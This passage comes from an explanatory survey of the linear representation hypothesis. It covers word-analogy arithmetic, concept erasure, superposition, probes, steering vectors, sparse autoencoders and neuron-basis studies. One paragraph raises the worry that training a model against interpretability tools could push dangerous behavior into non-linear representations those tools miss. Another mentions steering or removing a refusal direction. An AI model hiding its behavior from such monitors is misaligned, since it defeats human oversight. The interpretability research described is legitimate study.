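| Directions removed | Accuracy of a new linear classifier (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10, from hand-picked pairs | 80.7 |
| 10, found by the method | 54.4 |
| 35, found by the method | 49.3 |

After all 35 rounds, a small non-linear network could still recover gender with 85 percent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues inferred that gender is spread over dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

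That number depends partly on their method. Suppose the average male-biased and female-biased vectors differ by (2, 1), and the first classifier uses only the first coordinate. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves the averages differing by (0, 1), which the next classifier can use. Projecting out (2, 1) would instead make the averages equal in one step. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for this kind of removal, which brings the covariance between the vectors and the labels to zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that, for a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction once the space has been rescaled so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. After the removal, a linear predictor trained with an ordinary loss, such as logistic regression, does no better than a constant guess.

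Word vectors can still encode gender non-linearly when the male and female averages are equal. For example, if the male words lie at −2 and 2 on a line and the female words at −1 and 1, both averages are 0, so the formula removes nothing. The two groups can still be told apart by their distance from 0.

### From word vectors to a general hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, extended the idea to neural networks in general. They listed the observations that had led them to think of features as directions, beginning with king − man + woman and similar arithmetic in GANs. They qualified the word-vector result with a "but see" reference. The rest of the list concerned neurons inside deep networks, such as those in image classifiers that respond to curves, so their case did not rest on vector arithmetic alone.

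They also gave three reasons to expect linear representations. First, a neuron compares its input with a template by computing a weighted sum, and it responds more strongly the better the match, so the strength of a feature naturally becomes a length along a direction. Second, the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. Third, features with separate directions may help a network generalize beyond its training examples. For example, a layer that has learned how to respond to "red" from red squares could apply the same weights to red circles.

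Elhage and colleagues add that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's arithmetic. This is a weak argument, since a network without its few non-linear operations would reduce to a single matrix. The arguments from templates and from the next layer are better, but neither implies that the step from "not smiling" to "smiling" is the same for every face.

Use of the term "linear representation hypothesis" grew quickly after 2022. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the term and found five papers up to the end of 2022, then 11 new ones in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Three of the first five, from 1976, 2001 and 2007, used the term or a close variant in other senses, such as the idea that people picture numbers along a line. The counts don't measure how far the idea itself spread, because earlier researchers had used linear methods without the name.

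*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (Millidge, 2023) makes one of the most optimistic cases for linear interpretability. The post, which Millidge labels speculative, lists 15 pieces of circumstantial evidence. The first is that VAEs and GANs have directions for features like sunglasses and long hair, and that interpolating along them gives recognizable pictures. Others include the success of linear probes and the fact that averaging the weights of two image generators can produce one that works. Millidge argues that if networks are mostly linear inside, people could understand and control them with simple tools, and might even build lie detectors for them.

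The list mixes several kinds of linearity. About six of the 15 items concern a network's weights, and successfully merging two models does not imply that either one represents a smile as a direction. One commenter asked which quantities were meant to be linear. Another called the evidence "a big non sequitur" and proposed testing whether f(x + y) is close to f(x) + f(y). Millidge replied that the claim was about the space of features inside the network, not the function from input to output. He guessed that feature representations are 90 percent linear, but said the guess was uncalibrated.

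### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a feature can be read out from a layer. Researchers run labeled inputs through the network, record the activations h, and keep the network fixed while they fit weights w and a constant b. For a yes-or-no feature, the probe's estimate is

p(yes | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts a score into a probability, as in word2vec. Training maximizes the average log probability of the correct labels, and the researchers then measure accuracy on activations that they held out.

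White's use of a smile vector to detect smiles and the flat boundaries in *InterFaceGAN* are the closest precedents from image generators for reading out concepts linearly. Word analogies are a more distant precedent, since a constant offset between word vectors does not guarantee a linear readout.

Researchers can use linear probes without assuming that networks store features linearly. Lee and colleagues give the example of Hewitt and Manning, who in 2019 recovered sentence structure from a language model's activations. They kept the probe linear so that it could not learn to parse sentences itself. A large non-linear probe might compute the answer from raw information about the words, and researchers would then learn little about the network from its success.

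A probe can read a coordinate perfectly even if the later layers multiply it by zero, so an accurate probe is not evidence that the network uses the feature. Lee and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a representation contains a feature in linear form and whether the rest of the computation depends on it.

### Steering vectors

Steering vectors test the second question by changing the activation. A simple version takes the activations of two contrasting inputs, subtracts one from the other, and adds a multiple of the result to a new activation while the network is running:

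v = h₁ − h₂

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The arithmetic is the same as for adding a smile to a face, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) cites both the smile direction and word2vec's analogies as precedents. Its method, activation addition, needs as few as two example prompts and, unlike an earlier method, doesn't require running an optimization for each new vector.

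Steering requires that a concept's offset be approximately constant across inputs and that later layers respond to the added vector in the intended way. A vector computed from a single pair of prompts also contains every other difference between them. Radford and colleagues had a similar problem when they used single faces for vector arithmetic and got unstable results.

A related method removes a direction instead of adding one, with the same projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender. Yao and colleagues discuss a study by Arditi and colleagues that did both with a vector for refusing requests. When they added the vector, its length mattered. When they projected it out, they first scaled it to length 1, so only its direction mattered. Both edits worked, but they support slightly different claims. Adding the vector is evidence that refusal corresponds to a step of a certain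 size, while projecting it out is evidence that the network carries information about refusal along a line.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors start from a feature the researcher chose. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without the researcher choosing them first. This requires additive composition, in which an activation is a sum of feature directions.

The difficulty is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was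 absent 80 percent of the time, they stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, they stored all five, with the directions arranged in a pentagon.

The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, and their dot product is 0.31. If one feature is present with strength 1, its own direction gives a score of 1, its neighbors' directions give 0.31 and the other two give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the correct feature. If two non-neighboring features are both present with strength 1, each scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them scores 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the same procedure leaves only the absent feature. If features are rarely present together, this mistake is rare too, and storing five features instead of two can be worth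 the occasional error.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this compression. It turns an activation h into a long list x of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

x = max(0, Eh + b)

ĥ = c + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, E is a matrix, and b and c are constant vectors. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i x_i

where λ sets how heavily the method penalizes the use of many features, and the directions have a fixed length, so that the penalty can't be avoided by making them longer.

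The penalty is essential because many different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations. For example, (3, 3) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 6λ, or as 4.24 × (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 4.24λ. If many activations lie along that diagonal, training will favor a direction along it. Yao and colleagues note that without such a constraint, any invertible mixing of the features would rebuild the activations equally well.

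An autoencoder of this kind returns directions whether or not the network's features are directions. Given activations that lie on a circle, like those for the months in word embeddings, it could assign a separate direction to each part of the circle. It would reconstruct the activations well, but its list of features would not show that the activations form a circle. Good reconstruction therefore does not establish that the network itself uses those directions.

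### Objections to the inference

A word embedding is part of a network's first-layer weights, and a GAN's latent vector is random noise at the input. Neither is computed through many layers, but the activations that interpretability researchers want to understand usually are. The word-count explanation for parallel offsets may not apply to those activations.

This gap is narrower for VAEs and StyleGAN, where a deep encoder or mapping network computes the latent vector. These models show that a deep network can produce useful directions. But their designs encourage an orderly latent space, so they are weaker evidence that a network will do so without such help.

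Yao and colleagues object that evidence for one kind of linearity need not support another. Offsets and probe weights, for instance, behave differently when the coordinates change, so they shouldn't be used interchangeably, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. They argue that any claim about a representation should specify which coordinate changes leave the claim true, and that these must include every change that leaves the network's behavior the same.

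Attention layers, for example, compare a "query" vector with a "key" vector by taking their dot product. If we multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every key by 10, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the network's outputs. But the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Whether two concepts are perpendicular in query space therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. This rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, so the problem depends on where researchers measure.

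Smith's concern that linear tools can miss other kinds of features also applies to this evidence. Millidge went further, suggesting that people may only be able to recognize linear features. In that case, training a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behavior into non-linear representations that the tools cannot detect. A commenter suspected that researchers' familiarity with linear algebra "is a hammer that makes everything look like a nail".

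The literature gives some support to this worry. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the hypothesis. Nearly 40 assume it to justify a linear method, including *FluxSpace*, the image editor for flow models. Only 11 offer supporting examples, and six offer counterexamples. Researchers who assume linearity without trying a non-linear method can't rule out that one would have worked better.

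A further problem concerns the length of a vector. On the usual view, a direction determines which feature is present and the length determines how strongly. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, point out that non-linear layers need not respect this division. Suppose an activation lies along one direction with strength x, and the next layer computes

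(max(0, x), max(0, x − 2))

At x = 1 the result is (1, 0), and at x = 4 it is (4, 2), which points in a different direction. The later layers may therefore treat a strong version of a feature as a different feature. When Black and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's hidden activation for a picture of a cougar, the classifier changed its answer to cheetah.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposed describing networks by regions instead of directions. In a network whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum plus a constant, each combination of active neurons defines a region, called a polytope, where the network multiplies its input by a single matrix and adds a constant vector. A direction keeps its meaning within a region but can lose it outside. This fits the image results, where moving a face too far along an attribute direction turned it into another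 person.

Their tests gave mixed support to this account. As predicted, region boundaries were slightly denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. When they scaled an activation, the boundaries were densest at about half its original length, but the classifier often changed its answer far from the origin, where there were few boundaries. They had expected the answer to change where the scaled activation crossed many boundaries. Most of the directions they extracted from one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model, also seemed to have a single meaning across many regions.

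### Replies to the objections

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer some of these objections by redefining the features. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and that non-linear examples can often be redescribed as linear ones with more exotic features. The months on a circle, for instance, become two linear features, a sine and a cosine. This is reasonable if later layers use the sine and cosine, but if any set of features is allowed after the fact, no result could disprove the hypothesis.

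A commenter on Millidge's post offered a more substantive argument, based on superposition. When features share dimensions, each one interferes slightly with the others, and a linear response limits the resulting error. If a feature's value is off by 0.1, a linear response is off by 0.1 whatever the value was. A squared response is off by 0.01 when the feature is absent but by 0.21 when its value is 1. Networks that store many features at once might therefore learn to represent them linearly. The commenter suspected that a proof was possible but did not have one.

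A method can also be justified by its results. Black and colleagues criticize treating features as directions, but they acknowledge that it has led to much progress and that other researchers used it to understand some circuits well enough to rebuild them by hand. The regions they propose instead describe a network more completely but have not yet yielded features that people can understand separately. Lee and colleagues accept that findings from papers that assume the hypothesis are still valid observations about particular models and data, even if the hypothesis is false for them.

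This defense works better for some uses than for others. If a steering vector reliably makes a model more polite, users don't need a theory of representation to see that it works. Similarly, correct predictions on new data can justify trusting a probe. But a claim to have found all of a model's features, or to have removed one completely, depends on what the method could have missed. For example, the gender edit succeeded on its designers' measures, but a different kind of test was needed to detect the gender information that remained.

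## Testing the same structure inside language models

Repeating the analogy arithmetic on a transformer's activations is the closest test of whether the 2013 findings extend to modern language models. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) did this in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* with Llama-2-7b, whose activations have 4,096 entries. The arithmetic worked about half the time on raw activations and much more often after a suitable projection.

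### Word analogies in Llama-2

Because a word's activation depends on its context, Feucht and colleagues put every word in a task after the same phrase, such as "She travelled to". They saved the activation at the word's last token (tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model reads as single units). They ran the model on each word separately, so Athens and Greece never appeared in the same text. They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether Beijing was the nearest vector.

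This test was easier than the usual one because the possible answers were limited to words from the same task, not a whole vocabulary. But it was harder because the search could return the words in the question, and on some relations the wrong answers were often those words.

For capitals, the best accuracy with raw activations was about 50 percent. Feucht and colleagues suspected interference from information unrelated to meaning. Suppose that two coordinates encode meaning and a third encodes spelling, with Greece = (1, 0, 3), Athens = (1, 1, 0), China = (3, 0, 0) and Beijing = (3, 1, 4). Athens − Greece + China is (3, 1, −3), which is nearer to China than to Beijing. Without the third coordinate, the result is (3, 1), the same as Beijing.

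To remove such interference, they used the model's own attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier words. A head multiplies an activation x by a matrix V, which compresses it, and then by a matrix O, which expands it again, so OVx is what the head would copy from x. In earlier work, the same group had found "concept" heads, which copy a word's meaning, and "token" heads, which copy its exact form. They added up the matrices for the top 80 concept heads,

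L = Σ OV

and did the arithmetic on Lx instead of x. Accuracy on capitals rose to 80 percent, about what the model achieved when prompted with five worked examples. For relations between word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, the matrix from the token heads worked better. Feucht and colleagues give approximate figures of 30 percent before the projection and 80 percent after it.

Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but plural verbs, such as "searches", worked only with the matrix from the token heads. This makes sense, because the "s" on a verb mostly marks agreement with its subject and adds little meaning. Neither matrix could be expected to help with opposites, because the relation is symmetric and so, like synonymy, cannot have a constant offset.

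The improvement is good evidence that some offsets are nearly constant in a part of the activation that the model itself uses. Feucht and colleagues did not fit the matrices to the analogies, and accuracy held up when they reduced each matrix to its 256 strongest dimensions. However, the result for capitals doesn't establish a regular link between each country and its own capital. As in word embeddings, a general offset from countries to capitals, combined with closeness to China, could also give Beijing as the answer.

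### Offsets that the model adds itself

A model could have parallel offsets without ever using them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found cases in which the model's own computation includes such a step. Each feed-forward network in a transformer adds its output o to the residual stream x:

x → x + o

Merullo and colleagues asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland and applied the model's output layer to the residual stream after each layer to see which word ranked highest. At layer 18 the top word was "Poland". In layer 19, the feed-forward network's output changed it to "Warsaw".

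To test whether o meant "capital of" in general, they inserted it into a text that had nothing to do with capitals: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China". They replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with vectors taken from a single original prompt, and did the same for two other tasks:

| Task | Target word came first (%) | No real effect (%) |
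|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 21.3 | 37 |
| Capitalizing a word | 53.5 | 4 |
| Past tense | 7.8 | 19 |

The correct capital rose from roughly 10th to 3rd place on average. Irregular verbs improved about as much as regular ones, so the past-tense vector does more than add "-ed". But the vectors were far from reliable. One error gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia. In a larger model, GPT-J, only the capitalization vector had a strong effect.

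The mechanism also had the same limitation as word embeddings. Merullo and colleagues found it in one-to-one relations, such as country and capital, but not in many-to-one or many-to-many relations. When the prompt already contained the answer, the model did not depend on the mechanism, and removing some of the feed-forward networks did little harm.

### Counterfactual pairs and the output layer

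The output layer of a language model resembles word2vec. If λ(x) is the model's final vector for a context x, and γ(y) is its vector for a possible next word y, then

P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Park and colleagues used this to connect offsets, readouts and interventions. They start from counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ in only one concept, such as king and queen. Dividing one probability by the other gives

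log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The offset between two word vectors can therefore also be used as a set of weights to calculate, from the context, how strongly the model favors one word over the other. Park and colleagues say that a concept has a direction if all its offsets are positive multiples of one vector. This is weaker than requiring a constant offset, since the lengths may differ. When it holds, the same weights predict the choice between king and queen, man and woman, and every other pair that differs by that concept.

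Adding a vector v to λ changes the log ratio by v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). To move the model's choice toward "queen", v should have a positive dot product with the gender direction. To leave other concepts unchanged, v should have a dot product of zero with the directions for language, capital letters and anything else that can vary independently of gender.

Their measure of angle makes these two kinds of vector match. It replaces the ordinary dot product of u and v with

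uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. The reasoning is that learning whether a randomly chosen word is French or English reveals little about its gender, so the two concepts should be uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Take the example of man, woman, king and queen after doubling every second coordinate. The gender offset is (2, 2) and the royalty offset is (−1, 4), with an ordinary dot product of 6. The coordinates have variances 1.25 and 5 and are uncorrelated, so the new product is

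2 × (−1) / 1.25 + 2 × 4 / 5 = −1.6 + 1.6 = 0

This restores the right angle that the doubling had destroyed. The vector to add to the context is then Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the concept's direction. However, the reasoning allows a whole family of measures, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest without a principle that singles it out.

They tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7b, 22 of them from BATS. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the pair's offset extended along it. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the offsets lined up with the concept's direction much better than offsets between random words did.

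The directions could also be used to detect concepts in text and to change the model's predictions. The French–Spanish direction, computed from single words, separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. Adding the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and at higher strengths "king" dropped out of the top five. In general, adding the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

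Park and colleagues also reported that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under their measure. This is much weaker evidence, because almost any two unrelated vectors are close to perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. According to Lee and colleagues, Golechha and co-authors raised this objection in 2024 and showed that rescaling by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. The objection does not affect the agreement between offsets for the same concept, because those offsets would also be nearly perpendicular by chance.

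### An explanation from softmax training

Park and colleagues' argument does not explain why training should produce parallel offsets. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, using a simplified model of language. In this model, each word is a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of them and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

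Part of their explanation resembles the one for word embeddings. If the odds of a male word against a female word are the same in every context that leaves gender open, a model that matches those odds will have parallel gender offsets, at least in the part of the space that those contexts span.

The other part does not need equal odds. Some contexts rule words out, and a softmax can bring a probability close to zero only by making differences between dot products very large. Let Δ be the offset from a male word to its female counterpart, f₁ the vector of a context that requires a female word, and f₀ the vector of one that requires a male word. Jiang and colleagues study the loss

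exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

summed over all word pairs. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes each offset as follows:

Δ ← Δ + η [exp(−Δ · f₁) f₁ − exp(Δ · f₀) f₀]

Every pair moves along the same two vectors, f₁ and f₀. The loss never reaches zero, so the offsets keep growing, and the differences between their starting points matter less and less. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with the context vectors fixed, the cosine between any two of these offsets approaches 1.

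In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between word offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00, even though the concepts depended on each other in random ways. In Llama-2-7b, the offset between French and Spanish translations of the same passages agreed better with word offsets for language pairs than with unrelated word offsets, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. The theorem covers only one simplified part of training and describes its limit after unlimited time, so it explains why offsets tend to become parallel but doesn't predict how parallel they will be.

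### The gap between the last layer and the middle layers

Both theories describe only the last layer, where the model takes dot products between context vectors and word vectors. Park and colleagues say that they don't address the activations of intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues warn against citing these proofs to justify probes or steering vectors elsewhere in a network.

A study of features such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy in a 28-layer model found that linear probes and steering worked best at layer 15. Other researchers found that steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and less well toward the end. Most of the clearly non-linear codes that Lee and colleagues list come from the last layer. The theories predict linear structure at the end of the network, where it is often weaker, and nobody has explained why it is stronger in the middle.

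The choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of layer. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent accuracy at the fourth layer.

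Simple algebra explains how this can happen. Let m be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when m × t = 1. If the network encodes m and t as separate directions, no weighted sum of the two gives their product, so a linear probe can detect "mine" but not "black". A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose a different feature from the one the network uses.

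### Which relations become linear

Hernandez and colleagues tested a looser version of the analogy idea in 2024. Instead of a constant offset from subject to object, such as from a country to its capital, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b with

h_object = W h_subject + b

Here h_subject comes from a middle layer and h_object from the last. A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves every vector unchanged. In general W can stretch and rotate vectors, so the offsets from different countries to their capitals don't have to be parallel.

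Some relations, such as country and capital, fit this form well, but others, such as company and chief executive, did not, although the model had learned both. This shows that a language model can learn a fact without encoding the relation in this way.

In 2025, Merullo and another group of co-authors linked the difference to training data. According to Lee and colleagues, they found that linear relations in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B tended to appear only when the subjects and objects often occurred together in the training text. This matches the contrast between capitals and currencies in word embeddings.

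The evidence is a correlation, so it does not establish that appearing together is the cause. One reason for doubt is that analogies in word embeddings still worked after the deletion of every sentence that contained both words of a pair. Pairs that often appear together also tend to be made up of common words, and a model may learn better vectors for common words.

### Circles, spirals and magnitudes

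Other features have a clear structure that is not a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles in their middle layers, much like the circle of months in word embeddings. Here too, "one day later" has no constant offset, and no weighted sum of the coordinates increases steadily from Monday to Sunday. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis if that form requires every feature to be a single direction.

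A weighted sum can still easily pick out a single day. On a circle of radius 1, using Monday's coordinates as the weights gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a cut-off at 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Whether the circle is linear therefore depends partly on whether the feature is "day of the week", with seven values, or "Monday", which is present or absent. Under Anthropic's definition, which is based on addition and intensity, the whole circle could also count as linear. The title of Engels and colleagues' paper makes the narrower claim that not all features are "one-dimensionally linear".

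Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how a circle can arise among features that each have their own direction. They trained an autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Every word had one direction W_i in a smaller space, and the network rebuilt the list f by computing

max(0, WᵀWf + b)

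The directions for the 12 months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months in which writers use them most. Overlap between directions usually causes errors in superposition, but here it helps, because "Christmas" is more likely when "December" is present, and the overlap raises the score for "Christmas". In a smaller test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs instead, and with 12 it made all their directions perpendicular. The circle in that experiment arose from compressing correlated features and was fully compatible with an additive code.

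Numbers can form spirals. Lee and colleagues list spiral codes for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. A simple spiral for a number n, with c as a constant, would be

(cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cn)

The third coordinate gives the size of the number, and the first two give its last digit. Adding 10 therefore always shifts the vector by (0, 0, 10c), while the direction of the shift from adding 1 depends on the starting digit. Size can be read out linearly here, even though representing the whole number takes three coordinates. Like the circle, such a spiral is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one direction, but it is consistent with the claim that activations are sums of simple parts.

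Csordás and colleagues found a stronger counterexample in small GRUs, a type of recurrent network, trained to store and repeat sequences. The networks encoded a token's position by the length of a vector. For example, suppose that a is the direction for the token A, and that the network writes a for A in first place and 0.1a for A in second place. If the sequence contains A at most once, the coordinate along a is 1, 0.1 or 0. A weighted sum cannot be high at 0.1 and low at both 0 and 1, so no linear readout along this direction detects "A in second place". The code also conflicts with Anthropic's broader definition, in which length represents only intensity. But because the evidence comes from small recurrent networks rather than transformers, it shows that networks can learn such codes without showing that language models often do.

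### Why some steering vectors are unreliable

Steering can test whether a concept's offset is the same across inputs. Braun reviews evidence that steering vectors often work on average but have little effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on some inputs, and that strong steering can make the text worse. His own experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. For each behavior, the steering vector was the average difference in activations between answers that show the behavior and answers that do not.

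Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Fournier and colleagues measured the same kind of agreement for word offsets, and in steering it predicts whether an intervention will succeed. When the differences point in dissimilar directions, their average is a poor summary. For example, if the differences have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.04 with each other, their average cosine with the average vector is only about √0.04, or 0.2.

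Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction. Groups can be separable even if their offsets aren't parallel, so checking both separability and parallelism gives more information than a probe's accuracy alone.

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a vector. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, and the same behaviors tended to be easy or hard to steer with all of them. It is therefore misleading to call one successful vector *the* direction for a behavior. He concludes that steering fails when a straight line is too simple to approximate how the model represents the behavior. That fits his results, but inconsistent examples or a badly defined behavior could also make the differences point in different directions.

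### Single neurons as directions

Even if features are directions, researchers have to decide which directions to study. Superposition seemed to rule out the most obvious candidates, the individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, because many of them respond to unrelated inputs. In 2026, several groups reopened the question of whether individual neurons are worth studying.

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has an activation a, which is a single number, and a fixed output vector w. The layer's output is

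o = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

apart from any constant term. The output of such a layer is therefore an exact sum of directions by design. What has to be tested is whether the separate directions mean anything.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

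Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job, while another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. In an automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable. He attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that many neurons that seem mixed started with one idea and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The 90 percent figure comes from a preliminary audit, and he says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

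His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more controlled tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, which is easier than distinguishing them from closely related passages. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

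The sparsity result depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but even the lower figure is well above the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept. The number of neurons needed for each token grew about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. A larger model may therefore be harder to explain even if a smaller share of its neurons is active.

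The comparison with sparse autoencoders matters most for choosing directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the output vectors of selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

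These results challenge the view that researchers must learn a new set of directions to understand a network, but they are compatible with the idea that features are directions and with superposition in the residual stream. A language model has many more neurons across its layers than its residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represents only one concept. A single neuron is often not enough to account for a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to that fact.
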